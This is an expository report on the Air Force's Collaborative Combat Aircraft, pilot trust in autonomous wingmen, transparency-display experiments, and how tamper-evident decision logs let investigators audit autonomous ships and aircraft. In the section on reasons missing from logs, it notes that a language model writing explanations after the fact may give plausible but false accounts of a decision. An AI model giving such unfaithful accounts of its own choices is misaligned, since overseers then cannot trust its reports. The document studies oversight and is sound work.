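The Air Force ordered both types of CCA into production in June 2026, four months before the F-22 test. The budget request for fiscal year 2027 includes $2.37 billion for the programme, of which $996.5 million is for procurement (Stassis, 2026, *Air Force completes first-ever CCA live-fire test with Anduril YFQ-44A*). ExecutiveGov reports that the service wants 500 combat-ready aircraft by 2032 and 1,000 eventually.

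Tests have moved quickly since the order. The YFQ-44A fired a missile at a simulated target in July, and the YFQ-42A did so in November. *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers* (Stassis, 2026) reports that CCAs also flew together for the first time, using Shield AI's software, and practised tactics for fighting other aircraft beyond visual range. These tests show what the aircraft can do, but they give little evidence of whether an ordinary squadron would choose to take them along, because test crews and the Experimental Operations Unit fly with CCAs as their job.

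Pilots' workload could become an obstacle even if they trust the software. In *Pilots 'Risk Drowning In Data' When Controlling Future CCA Drones* (Trevithick, 2026), Cropsey warns that operators already face more than they can handle in real time, and that connecting CCAs could overwhelm them with data. The Air Force has not decided how many CCAs one pilot will direct, and proposals range from three to eight.

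If each CCA needs an order every five minutes, and giving the order and checking the result takes 15 seconds, three CCAs would take up 15 percent of the pilot's time and eight would take up 40 percent. Simulator studies have tried to measure the actual workload. Assigning fewer CCAs to each pilot would reduce it, but the Air Force would then need more pilots willing to use them. Flying all 500 at once would require about 63 pilots directing eight each, or 167 directing three each.

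The Air Force is therefore buying CCAs before it has enough evidence that crews will use them. Crews may be willing, but nobody has yet measured this in ordinary squadrons. Buying first has a practical justification, because pilots can't learn what a wingman does until they have one to fly with. F-16 pilots came to trust Auto GCAS only after the Air Force had installed it. But Auto GCAS came with the F-16 and worked in the background, whereas a squadron has to plan, launch and direct a CCA on every mission, so pilots who dislike it will find it much easier to leave behind than to use.

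The Air Force does not expect the first Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCAs) to enter service until around the end of the decade. Lieutenant Colonel Matthew Jensen, who commands the Experimental Operations Unit, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that his unit treats the software much like a student pilot. The software has to stay in its airspace and avoid other aircraft before it moves on to harder tasks.

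Both types are due to join a large exercise, Emerald Flag, in December 2026, according to Airforce Technology's *YFQ-42 CCA launches AIM-120 from internal bay*. *USAF's Fighter Drones To Make Debut In A Large Scale Exercise* (Trevithick, 2026) describes the exercise as a completely new opportunity to test how the drones work with crewed aircraft. The drones will also fly near crews who did not help develop them, and the distance those crews keep could be the first useful measure of their willingness to fly with them.

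## Experiments on showing operators what a machine intends

A cockpit display could show a fighter pilot what a Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA) is about to do and why. Researchers have tested such displays on students, pilots and other operators, mostly in simulators. More information often helps people use a machine's good advice, but there is less evidence that it helps them catch the machine's mistakes.

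### Three levels of transparency

Many of these experiments use a model of transparency that Chen and colleagues published in 2014. *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* describes the model's three levels. Level 1 covers what the system is doing, including its goals and proposed action. Level 2 adds its reasons. Level 3 adds its predictions of what will happen next and their uncertainty.

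Suppose an autonomous wingman turns right, towards the pilot, because it has detected another aircraft on its left. Its message to the pilot could cover all three levels.

| Level | Message | Words |
|---|---|---|
| 1: what it is doing | Turning right to avoid traffic. | 5 |
| 2: why | Aircraft detected on the left, two kilometres away, same altitude. | 10 |
| 3: what it expects | Will pass 300 metres behind you and return in 40 seconds. Contact 80 percent certain. | 15 |

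People read about four words a second, so Level 1 takes just over a second to read and the whole message takes seven and a half seconds. A pilot with five seconds before a possible collision could not finish reading it. The most urgent information, that the wingman will pass behind, comes after the reasons. A line on a map, like the path displays in mine vehicles, would show this faster. Auto GCAS also uses chevrons rather than words to show when a recovery will begin.

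The reasons in Level 2 are more useful when the pilot has time to check them. A pilot who reads that an aircraft is on the left can look for it on their own radar. Without the reason, a turn to avoid a false contact looks the same as a turn to avoid a real one.

### Whether people catch mistakes

*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024) compares a display that roughly matches Level 1 with one that roughly matches all three levels. In each of 200 trials, 131 undergraduates chose which of two uncrewed vehicles suited a mission better, based on travel time, fuel use and how easily others could spot the vehicle. A decision aid recommended one vehicle and was right 75 percent of the time. The basic display showed how the aid weighted the three criteria. The fuller display also showed the aid's calculations, including which factors, such as rain, it had taken into account.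 If the aid had overlooked the rain, the rain symbol was missing from its graph, so a careful participant could catch the error.

Half of the participants also saw how confident the aid was in each recommendation. These are the averages for the others.

| | Basic display | Fuller display |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted correct advice | 85% | 91% |
| Rejected wrong advice | 72% | 73% |
| Time to reach a correct decision | 11.9 seconds | 10.7 seconds |
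| Trust in the aid (1 to 5) | 2.3 | 2.6 |

Over 100 trials, these rates give about 82 correct decisions with the basic display and 86 or 87 with the fuller one. Nearly all of the gain came from participants accepting correct advice more often. They followed wrong advice about seven times with either display, although the fuller one contained the information needed to reject it.

Two changes cancelled each other out. Let H be the share of correct advice that people accept and F the share of wrong advice that they accept, and let z convert each share into standard deviations on a normal curve. Then:

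d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

The first number, d′, measures how well people tell correct advice from wrong advice. The second, c, measures their bias, with more negative values meaning that they accept advice more readily. With the fuller display, average d′ rose from 1.79 to 2.18 and c fell from −0.23 to −0.40, so participants became better at judging the advice but also more inclined to accept it. A calculation from the average rates suggests that if their bias had stayed the same, they would have rejected about 77 percent of the wrong advice instead of 73 percent.

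In this experiment the fuller display did not lead people to accept more wrong advice. But *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* cites a 2021 study by Bhaskara and colleagues in which greater transparency made people worse at rejecting wrong advice. It also describes an experiment in which researchers told participants beforehand how reliable the aid was. More transparency helped them reject wrong advice from the less reliable aid but not from the more reliable one, perhaps because they did not examine that aid's reasoning closely. This is a concern for autonomous wingmen, since pilots will probably fly only with ones that are usually right.

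Statements of confidence can also make a mistake more persuasive. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, the aid's recommendations were labeled "highly" confident, which participants knew meant 90 percent, or "somewhat" confident, which meant 60 percent. Participants accepted 36 percent of the wrong recommendations labeled highly confident and 26 percent of those labeled somewhat confident. They also accepted more of the correct ones when the label was "highly" confident, so the labels had no overall effect on accuracy.

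This extra trust was reasonable, because someone who accepted every highly confident recommendation would have been right 90 percent of the time, compared with about 88 percent for the participants. But the same policy could be unacceptable for a wingman if one of the wrong recommendations could cause a collision.

### Reading time and workload

The fuller display did not slow the students down, and they rated their workload slightly lower with it. But they had up to 25 seconds for each decision and no other tasks. Even with the fuller display, a correct decision took more than ten seconds on average, twice as long as the pilot in the wingman example has.

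Designers can reduce reading time by explaining a system before people use it. Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025), in *Transparent systems, opaque results*, gave participants an imperfect aid for a simplified ship collision-avoidance task. Telling them beforehand which features of the situation the aid considered made them follow its advice more and perform better. In a second experiment, showing the aid's confidence beside each recommendation brought no benefit. Pilots could similarly learn a wingman's rules in training, so the display would need to show only what is specific to the current turn.

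*Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022) reviews 17 controlled experiments published up to January 2021, about half of them in military settings. Most pointed towards better performance and situation awareness, without extra workload, when people responded to a machine's proposals or supervised it. The results varied with the task and with how well designers had built the information into the main display.

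Rajabiyazdi's meta-analysis of ten studies did not show that transparency improves task performance on average. Both reviews can be right if the effect is usually positive but small, or large in some tasks and absent in others. In either case, a good result with one display is weak evidence that another will work.

Operators can also rate a display more highly without making better decisions, so ratings alone don't show a manufacturer whether the display improves them. In *Deciphering Automation Transparency*, Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues tested extra information on a display with and without the recommendation it usually accompanies. More information led to faster decisions, lower reported workload and higher trust. But it improved people's decisions only when they also had a recommendation, even though they seemed to examine the information more closely without one.

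### The US Army's test of displays and handovers

Pilots have more to do at once than the students did. In *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, Vogl, Atchley and colleagues (2025) gave 24 US Army aviators four simultaneous tasks on a desktop simulator: responding to warning lights, tuning radios, tracking a target and balancing fuel tanks. Software estimated each aviator's workload and could take over a task when the workload was too high, then give it back when the workload was too low. The software performed the task about as well as a novice.

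Each aviator completed four ten-minute sessions, one for each combination of display and handover. The transparent display had an extra panel showing the estimated workload and the thresholds at which the software would act. The opaque display had only a switch for each task. In a voluntary handover, the software suggested a change and the aviator decided whether to make it. In a forced handover, the software made the change and the aviator could not reverse it.

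Vogl and colleagues conclude that transparency increased workload (p = 0.002) and recommend opaque displays with voluntary handovers as the default. Their figures make the workload finding doubtful. It combines performance scores, body measurements and the aviators' workload ratings, but the ratings hardly differed, averaging about 61 on a 100-point scale with both displays. The scores for handling several tasks at once were better with the transparent display (0.80 against 0.63), as were those for responding to the warning lights, although the text describes the opposite.

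The results for awareness have a similar problem. According to the text, aviators using the opaque display were better at anticipating what would happen next, but in the table they averaged 0.29 out of 1 on those questions, against 0.63 with the transparent display. The text and table agree only on understanding of the current situation, where scores were higher with the opaque display, at 0.78 against 0.70. One of the two must be wrong about the other results, so the study is poor evidence that transparency overloads pilots.

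The finding on handovers is more consistent. Aviators understood the situation better when they made the changes themselves, scoring 0.85 and 0.82 with the two displays, against 0.70 and 0.57 when the software forced the changes. Memory may explain part of this difference, because one question asked which tasks had been automated in the previous round, and people remember a change better if they made it themselves. Aviators were slightly worse at noticing the current state of the simulator when they made the changes themselves, and the type of handover had no significant effect on workload.

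Transparency had no significant effect on trust (p = 0.098), but voluntary handover was associated with higher trust (p = 0.002). This difference came mainly from where the aviators looked, since their answers to a trust questionnaire did not differ significantly. With forced handovers, they spent about twice the share of their time watching the fuel task while the software ran it. Vogl and colleagues interpret this as distrust, but the aviators also had a good reason to watch the task, because the software could hand it back without asking.

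### When one of four wingmen fails

A pilot who directs several CCAs has to decide how much to trust the others after one makes a mistake. In a 2009 study, Keller and Rice found that errors by an unreliable part of a system lowered people's trust in its reliable parts. Researchers call this the pull-down effect, or contagion. If it applies to CCAs, errors by one aircraft could lead a pilot who directs four to stop using all of them.

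Joseph Lyons, who also studied F-16 pilots' trust in Auto GCAS, tested this with colleagues in a realistic cockpit simulator. Dolan (2024) reports in *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms sheds light on the dynamics* that 13 experienced fighter pilots, some of them retired, each flew six scenarios with four simulated CCAs. In four of the scenarios, one CCA made an error. The pilots watched for unusual behaviour, reported it and then chose one CCA to strike a ground target.

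In *The contagion effect of trust in multi-UAV systems*, a set of slides about the experiment, Mator and Piper write that the unreliable aircraft fell behind in formation and then corrected itself. If the pilot did not report this within 20 seconds, an air battle manager pointed it out over the headset. After each scenario, the pilots rated their trust in each aircraft and how mentally demanding it had been to work with.

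The pilots' distrust of the unreliable aircraft did not spread significantly to the reliable ones. In some scenarios the four aircraft were of two types, called "Snake" and "Lion", to test whether this would help pilots judge them separately, but it made no significant difference. The unreliable aircraft added to the pilots' workload, and pilots reported less workload with aircraft they trusted more. Trust itself may not have reduced the work, because an aircraft that falls behind both loses trust and needs more watching.

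Thirteen pilots are too few to rule out a modest pull-down effect. A simple paired comparison with 13 pilots has an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect only if the effect is large, at least about 0.85 standard deviations. Lyons told Dolan that this was a single small study that others needed to replicate. The error was also mild, and the pilots always learned which aircraft had made it. Distrust might spread more easily after a near miss, or when a pilot cannot tell which of the four aircraft sent a wrong report.

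Some spread of distrust from one aircraft to the others would also be reasonable. If one CCA lags because its engine is worn, the pilot has little reason to doubt the other three. But if the cause is a software error, the others may share it, as they would have shared the autopilot fault that caused the YFQ-42A crash. Pilots therefore need to know what kind of fault has occurred before deciding how far to extend their distrust, and Level 2 information is a good way to show them.

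### How trust follows accuracy

Scielzo and Lin (2025), in *Effects of Human-Machine Interface Recommendation Accuracy on Trust*, varied how often the advice was right rather than how much information came with it. Fourteen military pilots and 14 people with little or no flying experience sat in an F-16 simulator and used a tablet to direct four CCAs against enemy air defences. In each of four missions, they classified five radar contacts as real targets or decoys. The tablet combined the CCAs' sensor data into a confidence score for each contact, and participants were to treat a score above 80 percent as a recommendation to attack. In the inaccurate condition, the scores were misleading.

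Participants could rate their trust from 1 to 5 on the tablet at any time, and the rating box blinked after 45 seconds without a rating. The researchers gave more weight to ratings made soon after participants learned whether they had classified a contact correctly. Trust averaged 3.8 in the two missions with mostly accurate recommendations and 2.4 in the other two. Participants also followed more of the recommendations and classified more contacts correctly when the system was accurate.

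Trust seemed to depend on how a mission began. It did not differ significantly between a mission with five good recommendations and one with three good followed by two bad, or between a mission with five bad recommendations and one with three bad followed by two good. But trust was clearly higher when three good recommendations were followed by two bad ones than when three bad ones were followed by two good ones. Those two missions also differed in overall accuracy (60 percent against 40), so the order may not explain the whole gap. The finding is also less certain because the paper's design table gives different sequences for two of the missions.

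If first impressions do last, a wingman that starts well and then degrades is especially dangerous, because the pilot may keep following its advice. Participants in the simulator soon learned whether each decision had been right. A pilot in combat may not find out until after landing, if at all, so trust may follow accuracy less closely.

Contrary to expectation, the continuous trust ratings did not correlate significantly with performance, although scores on a questionnaire given after each mission did (r = 0.41 with correct classifications). Giving participants hostile boats to avoid may not have made the missions much harder, so the study provides little evidence about trust under heavy workload. The researchers also wanted to infer trust from wrist sensors, but the simulator's metal shell interfered with the wireless signal. Only the heart data were usable, and they differed very little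 between the moments around feedback and the rest of the mission. CAE, the training company that employs both researchers, funded the study.

### Measuring trust in flight

Real flight involves physical danger that simulators lack. In *Calibrating Pilot Awareness in Autonomous Combat Aircraft* (2026), Kyle Smith of Edwards Air Force Base and Thomas Schnell of the University of Iowa studied pilots during live combat manoeuvres. The pilots did other combat tasks while software appeared to be flying their aircraft. Smith and Schnell measured where the pilots looked, how they moved their heads, their workload, their performance and their trust. The pilots performed better, trusted the software more and had a lower workload when they had a system designed to help them divide their attention between monitoring the software and their other work.

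More trust is an improvement only if the software is reliable enough to justify it. Highland, Schnell and colleagues measured possible signs of trust in real time in an earlier live-flight study with nine pilots, *Towards Human Objective Real-Time Trust of Autonomy Measures for Combat Aviation*. They noted that researchers still had to work out whether a given level of trust was appropriate, too high or too low. A pilot who rarely looks at the flight instruments may trust the software, or may be too busy to check on it. To tell whether the pilot's trust is appropriate, researchers also have to measure how likely the software was to fail at that moment.

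The amount of trust a pilot needs to leave the software in control also changes during a flight. In the tests of Ribbit's optionally piloted aeroplane, Wang and colleagues plotted this threshold beside the crew's trust, both on a scale from 0 to 1. The threshold was lowest during taxiing and highest during landing. A pilot whose trust stayed at 0.7 would leave the software in control when the threshold was 0.4 but take over if it rose to 0.8.

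The threshold can also be higher for software than for a person. Some of the Ribbit tests required rapid, repeated control movements to find out how the aeroplane responded. Pilots accepted larger and faster movements when they flew the aeroplane themselves than when the software did, even though they knew the software had finer control. They may have wanted to feel in control during an uncomfortable manoeuvre, and more information on a display might not change that.

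The crew reconstructed these curves afterwards, and they are more a way to think about trust than a measurement of it. They still help explain why a single rating after a flight may not predict what a pilot will do. A pilot could give a CCA a high rating for the whole mission and still refuse to let it rejoin in close formation. Researchers could test this by asking for a rating in each phase and recording how close the pilot lets the aircraft come.

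### Crews without a display

Most of these experiments tested the person supervising the machine. A pilot in another squadron, or an officer on a passing ship, may have no display of what the machine intends and no way to give it orders. *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human–Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (Zhang, Xu and Guedes Soares, 2025) examined 100 studies of autonomous and remotely operated ships. It deals mainly with operators in control centres ashore, but notes that seafarers near these ships also find opaque software hard to understand or predict.

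A better display ashore does not help those seafarers unless the operator passes the information on. Zhang and colleagues support standard ways for ships to share their routes and intentions, which would give nearby crews some of the information in Levels 1 and 3. The reasons for a ship's actions may matter less to these crews than to its operator, since they cannot correct its software and mainly need to know where it will go. Military aircraft can share less of this information because doing so could reveal them to an enemy.

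Where an autonomous system cannot share its plans, an early, obvious turn may help nearby crews more than a detailed explanation on a screen ashore. The simulator studies of ship encounters by Conceição and colleagues and by Baldvinsson tested people on the other vessel, but they varied how the ship those people met was labelled or how it behaved, not what it shared about its plans. An experiment could have officers or pilots meet the same autonomous vessel or aircraft with and without a view of its planned path, and compare how much room they leave it.

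## Decision logs and what they can prove

A decision log is a time-stamped record of what an autonomous system sensed, inferred and chose, and of the commands it received. Officers and pilots who cannot see the system's plans may be able to use the log afterwards to find out why it surprised them. If an aircraft turns unexpectedly, the squadron can use the log to learn why that evening, and it can help engineers correct a fault before the next mission, but it cannot help a pilot during the five seconds of the turn. Advocates of auditable systems also expect crews to trust a machine more if someone can check its decisions, but that is a separate claim and harder to establish.

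### What an auditable log contains

Large aircraft have carried flight recorders since 1958, and modern recorders store more than 1,000 measurements, such as speed, altitude and the positions of the controls. These measurements show what the aircraft did, and investigators can often learn why from the pilots. On an autonomous aircraft, the recorder also has to capture the software's decisions.

*An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) proposes a draft standard for data recorders in robots that interact with people. The draft includes fields for sensor readings, the movement the software ordered from each motor, the movement that followed, and each decision with its reason. Comparing the ordered movement with the actual one would help trace an autopilot fault like the one behind the YFQ-42A crash. But all these fields are optional, so a robot could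 comply without recording any decisions.

A log is auditable if someone other than the builder can use it to reconstruct and check what happened. That takes at least eight kinds of information.

| Item | Why an investigator needs it |
|---|---|
| Sensor inputs | To check whether a detected object was real |
| Inferred objects, with confidence | To compare what the software identified with the raw data |
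| Options considered | To find out whether a better move was available |
| Rule or objective applied | To judge the choice against the system's instructions |
| Action taken | To check that the machine did what the software chose |
| Human commands | To separate the operator's part from the software's |
| Software version and settings | To repeat the calculation with the same program |
| Synchronised time | To put events on different machines in order |

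A log can easily miss human commands because they may come from somewhere else. Maritime UK's *MASS UK Industry Conduct Principles and Code of Practice Version 7* (2023), an industry code, notes that the operator of an uncrewed vessel may be ashore, and recommends recording both the operator's commands and the vessel's response. The clocks used for the two sets of records then have to agree. Winfield and colleagues include both the robot's clock time and the recorder's in each record, in case they differ.

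### Detecting tampering

The people who hold a log may have an interest in what it shows, so an investigator needs to know whether anyone has changed it. One method uses a hash function, which turns any piece of data into a short code. Even a small change to the data produces a different code, called a hash. In a hash chain, the recorder calculates each hash from the current record and the previous hash:

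hᵢ = H(rᵢ, hᵢ₋₁)

Here rᵢ is record number i, hᵢ is its hash and H is the hash function. In a toy version, H adds the record to three times the previous hash and keeps the last two digits, starting from a previous hash of zero. Records of 12, 40 and 7 then give hashes of 12, 76 and 35. If someone later changes the 40 to 41, an investigator who recalculates the chain will get 12, 77 and 38, which differ from the stored hashes from the second record onward.

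A forger could defeat the toy version by changing two records so that the last hash stayed the same. Real hash functions such as SHA-256 make this infeasible. But a forger who controls the whole log can still change a record and recalculate every hash after it. To prevent this, the ship or aircraft has to regularly send its latest hash to someone else. A SHA-256 hash is 32 bytes, so sending one a minute takes about 46 kilobytes a day. Nobody can read the log from its hashes, so a navy could deposit them with an outside body and keep the contents secret.

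The draft by Winfield and colleagues does not chain its records. Each record has its own checksum, calculated with a simpler type of hash. The checksum detects accidental damage, but a forger who altered a record could easily recalculate it. Even a well-protected chain does not reveal whether data was false when it entered the log, or whether there were events that the software never recorded.

### Six entries from an unexpected turn

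Suppose an uncrewed ship is heading north at 15 knots. A crewed ferry, 3 nautical miles west and 3 north of it, is heading east at the same speed, so the two would collide in 12 minutes. The uncrewed ship is on the ferry's starboard side, so the ferry must give way and its officer expects the uncrewed ship to hold its course. The uncrewed ship instead turns 30 degrees to starboard. Its log contains these entries.

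| Time | Entry |
|---|---|
| 14:00:00 | Software version 4.2 running. Clock matches satellite time. Operator ashore orders a northerly course at 15 knots. |
| 14:02:00 | Radar and camera both detect an object 1.5 miles dead ahead. |
| 14:02:02 | Objects identified: drifting boat ahead (92 percent confidence), ferry to port (99 percent). |
| 14:02:03 | Options: hold course and hit the boat in six minutes, or turn 30 degrees to either side and pass 0.75 miles from the boat and 1.1 miles from the ferry. |
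| 14:02:04 | Rules: stay half a mile from every vessel, and do not turn to port for a vessel on the port side. Choice: 30 degrees to starboard. |
| 14:02:40 | Ship on its new heading, as ordered. No command from shore since 14:00:00. |

The turn was a sound choice. It surprised the ferry's officer because the drifting boat was more than three miles from the ferry and too small to see. Engineers have no fault to correct, although the operator might decide to announce such turns by radio.

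Other causes could have produced the same turn. The officer on the ferry could not have told them apart, but the log would have been different for each one.

| Cause | What the log would contain instead |
|---|---|
| Sensor fault | The radar detects an object ahead, but the camera images show only rain. The software still identifies a boat. |
| Planning fault | The software correctly places the boat a mile to one side of the ship's path, but calculates that the ship will hit it. |
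| Late human command | There is no boat. The operator ordered a turn to starboard at 14:00:20 to avoid a different vessel, and the ship received the order at 14:02:04. |

In the case of the late command, the ship travelled nearly half a mile between the operator sending the order and the ship receiving it. This finding depends on accurate clocks. If the clock ashore was 100 seconds slow, the operator sent the order at 14:02:00 and the link delayed it by only four seconds. An investigator who relied on the logged time would blame the radio link for the operator's mistake.

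The computers' log may not match what was on the water. If the radar and the camera had both produced a false boat, the six entries would be the same as for a real one. To tell the difference, the investigator would need evidence from outside the ship, such as the ferry's radar recordings. Operators of the Patriot batteries in 2003 had the same difficulty when several radars showed the same nonexistent missile.

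### Replaying the decision

An investigator who has the recorded sensor data and the right version of the software can rerun the decision. If the software chooses the same turn, the investigator can use counterfactual testing, changing one input at a time to see whether the choice changes.

In the ferry example, the investigator can delete the drifting boat and rerun the software. If the ship now holds its course, the boat was a cause of the turn. The investigator can also put the boat back and lower the software's confidence in it in steps from 92 percent. If the ship still turns at 20 percent, it will probably turn for many rain clouds too. Crews can use tests like these to learn what to expect in situations that have not happened yet, which they cannot learn from the original log alone.

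Testing one change at a time can mislead when there are two sufficient causes. Suppose two drifting boats lay ahead, and either would have made the ship turn. Deleting either one alone leaves the turn unchanged, so a careless tester would conclude that neither mattered. Testing every combination of deletions avoids this mistake. A computer can try all 1,024 combinations for ten nearby objects, but the number grows to more than a million for 20.

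Replay also fails if the log leaves out something that affected the choice. Some software uses random numbers or carries information over from earlier in the voyage, and the order in which several processors finish their work can affect the result. The recorder has to save all of these details. If ten replays of the same data give seven turns to starboard and three to port, either the log is incomplete or the software lacks the repeatable behaviour that Jbeily wants from a wingman.

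Editing the recorded data can also create conflicts that real sensors might never produce, for example if the investigator deletes the boat from the radar data but leaves it in the camera images. Replay covers only the first few moments after a changed decision. If the uncrewed ship had held its course, the ferry's officer would have acted differently, so the investigator would need a simulator and assumptions about the officer to work out what would have happened next.

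### Reasons that the log does not contain

*Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) proposed recording the internal states of a robot's "ethical governor" so that an investigator could discover "exactly why the robot made an incorrect decision". The governor is the part of the software that applies ethical reasoning to the robot's actions. The proposal is plausible if the governor applies explicit rules. The uncrewed ship's fifth log entry names two rules, and anyone can check whether a turn to starboard follows from them.

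A neural network has no such list of rules. It multiplies and adds its inputs using numbers it learned in training, often many millions of them. A log of its inputs and outputs shows what it did, but many different reasons could fit the same log. Suppose a network has steered around 200 boats, all with white hulls. It may have learned to avoid boats, or just white shapes. Both explanations fit all 200 entries, but if the second is correct, the ship could hit a boat with a dark hull. *Trust or Bust* (Cools and Maathuis, 2024), a review of 45 articles on autonomous weapons, describes this opacity as a problem wherever decisions need to be transparent.

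If the log also recorded the network's internal values, researchers could sometimes match them to recognisable features, such as the outline of a hull. But these values are still only numbers that do not explain the decision, and a squadron could not interpret them in an ordinary debrief.

Another program can write an explanation afterwards, as the commander of the Air Force's Experimental Operations Unit would like a language model to do. The explanation may fit the log and still be false, because the program may have no access to the calculation behind the choice and can then only suggest a likely reason. For example, if a vessel turns because of a late command from shore and the log omits that command, the program may attribute the turn to the nearest boat. Developers may also have trained the program on explanations that people found convincing, whether or not they were correct.

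Some explanations come from a simpler model that imitates the network. Suppose the simpler model matches the network on 95 of 100 choices, and crews ask for explanations only of the ten that surprise them. If all five mismatches are among those ten, half of the explanations that crews read will describe reasoning that leads to a different choice, which the 95 percent average would not show.

Counterfactual testing can partly check an explanation. If the ship turned to avoid the boat, it would not have turned without the boat. If it still turns in a test without the boat, the explanation is false or leaves out another cause. If it holds its course, the result supports the explanation, although the network may have reacted to the boat's white hull.

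### What the rules require

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), known as Directive 3000.09, sets out US policy on autonomous weapons. It applies the department's ethical principles for artificial intelligence, one of which is that systems should be "traceable". This means relevant staff must understand the technology, and its methods, data sources and design documents must be transparent and auditable. The principle mainly concerns how people develop and understand a system. It does not specify which decisions an aircraft must record in flight or how long the records must be kept.

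The directive is also due to change. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an update within 90 days, by 3 September, and a review every year after that. A week later Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to the defence secretary asking how the department would protect troops if a revision sped up fielding or shortened testing. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) quotes his warning that weaker safeguards would risk friendly fire. Shorter testing would make logs more important, because more faults would first appear on real missions.

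The Pentagon does not always follow its own guidelines. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes an October report by the GAO, Congress's auditors, who surveyed one official from each of ten AI projects. Four said their project's requirements were not aligned with the department's tenets for responsible AI, which come from a 2021 memo and are not binding. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system once it was in use, and a decision log is of little use if nobody is assigned to read it. The ten projects are a small sample of more than 300, and some were at an early stage.

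A newer Pentagon rule is more specific. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* reports that since 8 September 2026 software teams have had to record the AI models, versions and significant datasets they use to generate or test software. Investigators could use these records to trace a faulty turn to AI-written code if a decision log had first led them to the code.

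NATO's 2021 principles for the responsible use of AI include explainability and traceability. The UK Ministry of Defence adopted a principle of "understanding" in 2022, and in 2024 it issued a directive on dependable AI, JSP 936, to put its principles into practice. Like the Pentagon's principle, these are broad aims that leave the contents of a vehicle's log to more detailed requirements or to contracts.

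Merchant shipping has gone further. IMO's *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)* (2026) states that ships should keep logged data for at least 30 days, in enough detail to restore a complete record of operations, including any automated decision-making. Under the Code, national authorities and marine investigators should receive the data on request, and centres that operate ships remotely should have tamper-proof storage. The Code also calls for explainable, auditable software, in almost the same words as the Pentagon's principle of traceability.

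The Code does not list the eight items in the table above or require hash chains, so one builder might record every option the software considered, while another might record only its final choice. It also does not give officers on other ships the right to see the log. DNV's *IMO MSC 111* (2026), a summary by the ship-classification society, notes that the experience-building phase will gather information on data formats and who has access to the data. That could lead to a common format before the Code becomes mandatory.

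Cars have a narrower but binding rule, UN Regulation No. 157, in force since 2021. It covers cars that can keep themselves in their lane without the driver's constant attention. Countries that apply it require a recorder that stores events such as the driver switching the system on, the system asking the driver to take over, and the start of an emergency manoeuvre. These records help establish whether the driver or the car was in control, but they do not show why the car braked.

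IEEE 7001, a voluntary engineering standard from 2021, calls for something closer to a full decision log. It defines levels of transparency from 0 to 5 for different groups, including users, bystanders and accident investigators. For investigators, the higher levels call for a record of the system's decisions and the reasons for them. A buyer could require a particular level in a contract.

The European Union's AI Act will require high-risk systems to record events automatically, but it excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The MASS Code also excludes warships and naval auxiliaries, so neither set of logging rules covers an uncrewed warship that meets a ferry. The Code would cover an uncrewed merchant ship on the same route, although the ferry's officer has the same need for an explanation in either case.

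### From logs to trust

The argument that logs build trust rests on four premises:

1. The log is complete.
2. Crews, or people they trust, can read it.
3. Someone fixes the faults it reveals.
4. Crews hear about the fixes.

If each of the four premises held in 80 percent of incidents, independently of the others, all four would hold in only 41 percent. In practice the premises are linked, because secrecy can stop crews both from reading a log and from hearing about a fix.

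**Completeness.** Autonomous vehicles produce far more data than most recorders can keep. Six cameras, each producing 5 megabytes a second, fill about 2.6 terabytes a day, or 78 terabytes over the 30-day period in the MASS Code. Ten decision entries a second, at one kilobyte each, fill less than a gigabyte a day. A ship can therefore keep every decision but may have to discard most of its raw images. It could save images only around unusual events, but if the software fails to detect a fishing boat, it registers no unusual event, and the ship may discard the images that would have shown the boat.

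Recorders with limited storage also overwrite their oldest data. *Robot Accident Investigation* (2020) gives typical capacities of 17 to 25 hours for an aircraft's flight recorder and as little as 30 seconds for a car's. An uncrewed ship with a 25-hour recorder could overwrite the record of a strange turn long before it reached port.

The worst failures may destroy the log along with the vehicle. Suppose 100 autonomous aircraft each make one surprising turn, ten of the turns are due to faults, and four of those ten aircraft crash where nobody can recover them. The 96 remaining logs contain six faults, or about 6 percent instead of 10, so the system looks safer than it is. Sending the log by radio during the flight would avoid this, but could reveal the aircraft to an enemy.

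Military secrecy can keep a complete log from the people who need it. According to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023), Pentagon officials repeatedly declined to say which weapons had undergone the review that Directive 3000.09 requires. Crews from allied countries are even less likely to see the logs. Cools and Maathuis warn that secrecy about autonomous weapons can increase uncertainty among allies. Allied crews may have to fly near these weapons, as the British Tornado crew had to fly near an American Patriot battery.

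The manufacturer may also own the data or the format. For a CCA, an investigator would need records from the companies behind both layers of software. The Air Force owns the standard that connects the layers, and it could require every aircraft to log the messages between them in a format the Air Force itself can read.

Few pilots will want to read thousands of log entries, so they need someone to do it for them. Hobbs, Lyons and colleagues (2022), in *Space Trusted Autonomy Readiness Levels*, point out that several groups must each come to trust an autonomous spacecraft, including the engineers and testers who develop it and the operators who decide how much to use it. A log may satisfy the engineers without changing the operators' minds. The specialists that the U.S. Naval Institute article proposed for each air wing could help, because they would have security clearance and aircrew would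 know them personally.

Recording a fault does not ensure that anyone will fix it. Testers knew before 2003 that Patriot could mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles, but nobody corrected the fault. The YFQ-42A's makers had a corrected aircraft in the air 44 days after the crash. The difference was probably due to pressure as well as evidence, since the crash had stopped the company's flights and given it a strong reason to act. A strange turn that harms nobody creates much less pressure, even if the log shows a serious fault.

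The Army did not send the Patriot units in Kuwait its report of false missile tracks in Jordan. The video of the F-16 student's rescue reached other pilots, who could understand it without any training in software. A squadron might learn more from a two-minute reconstruction of a surprising turn than from the full log.

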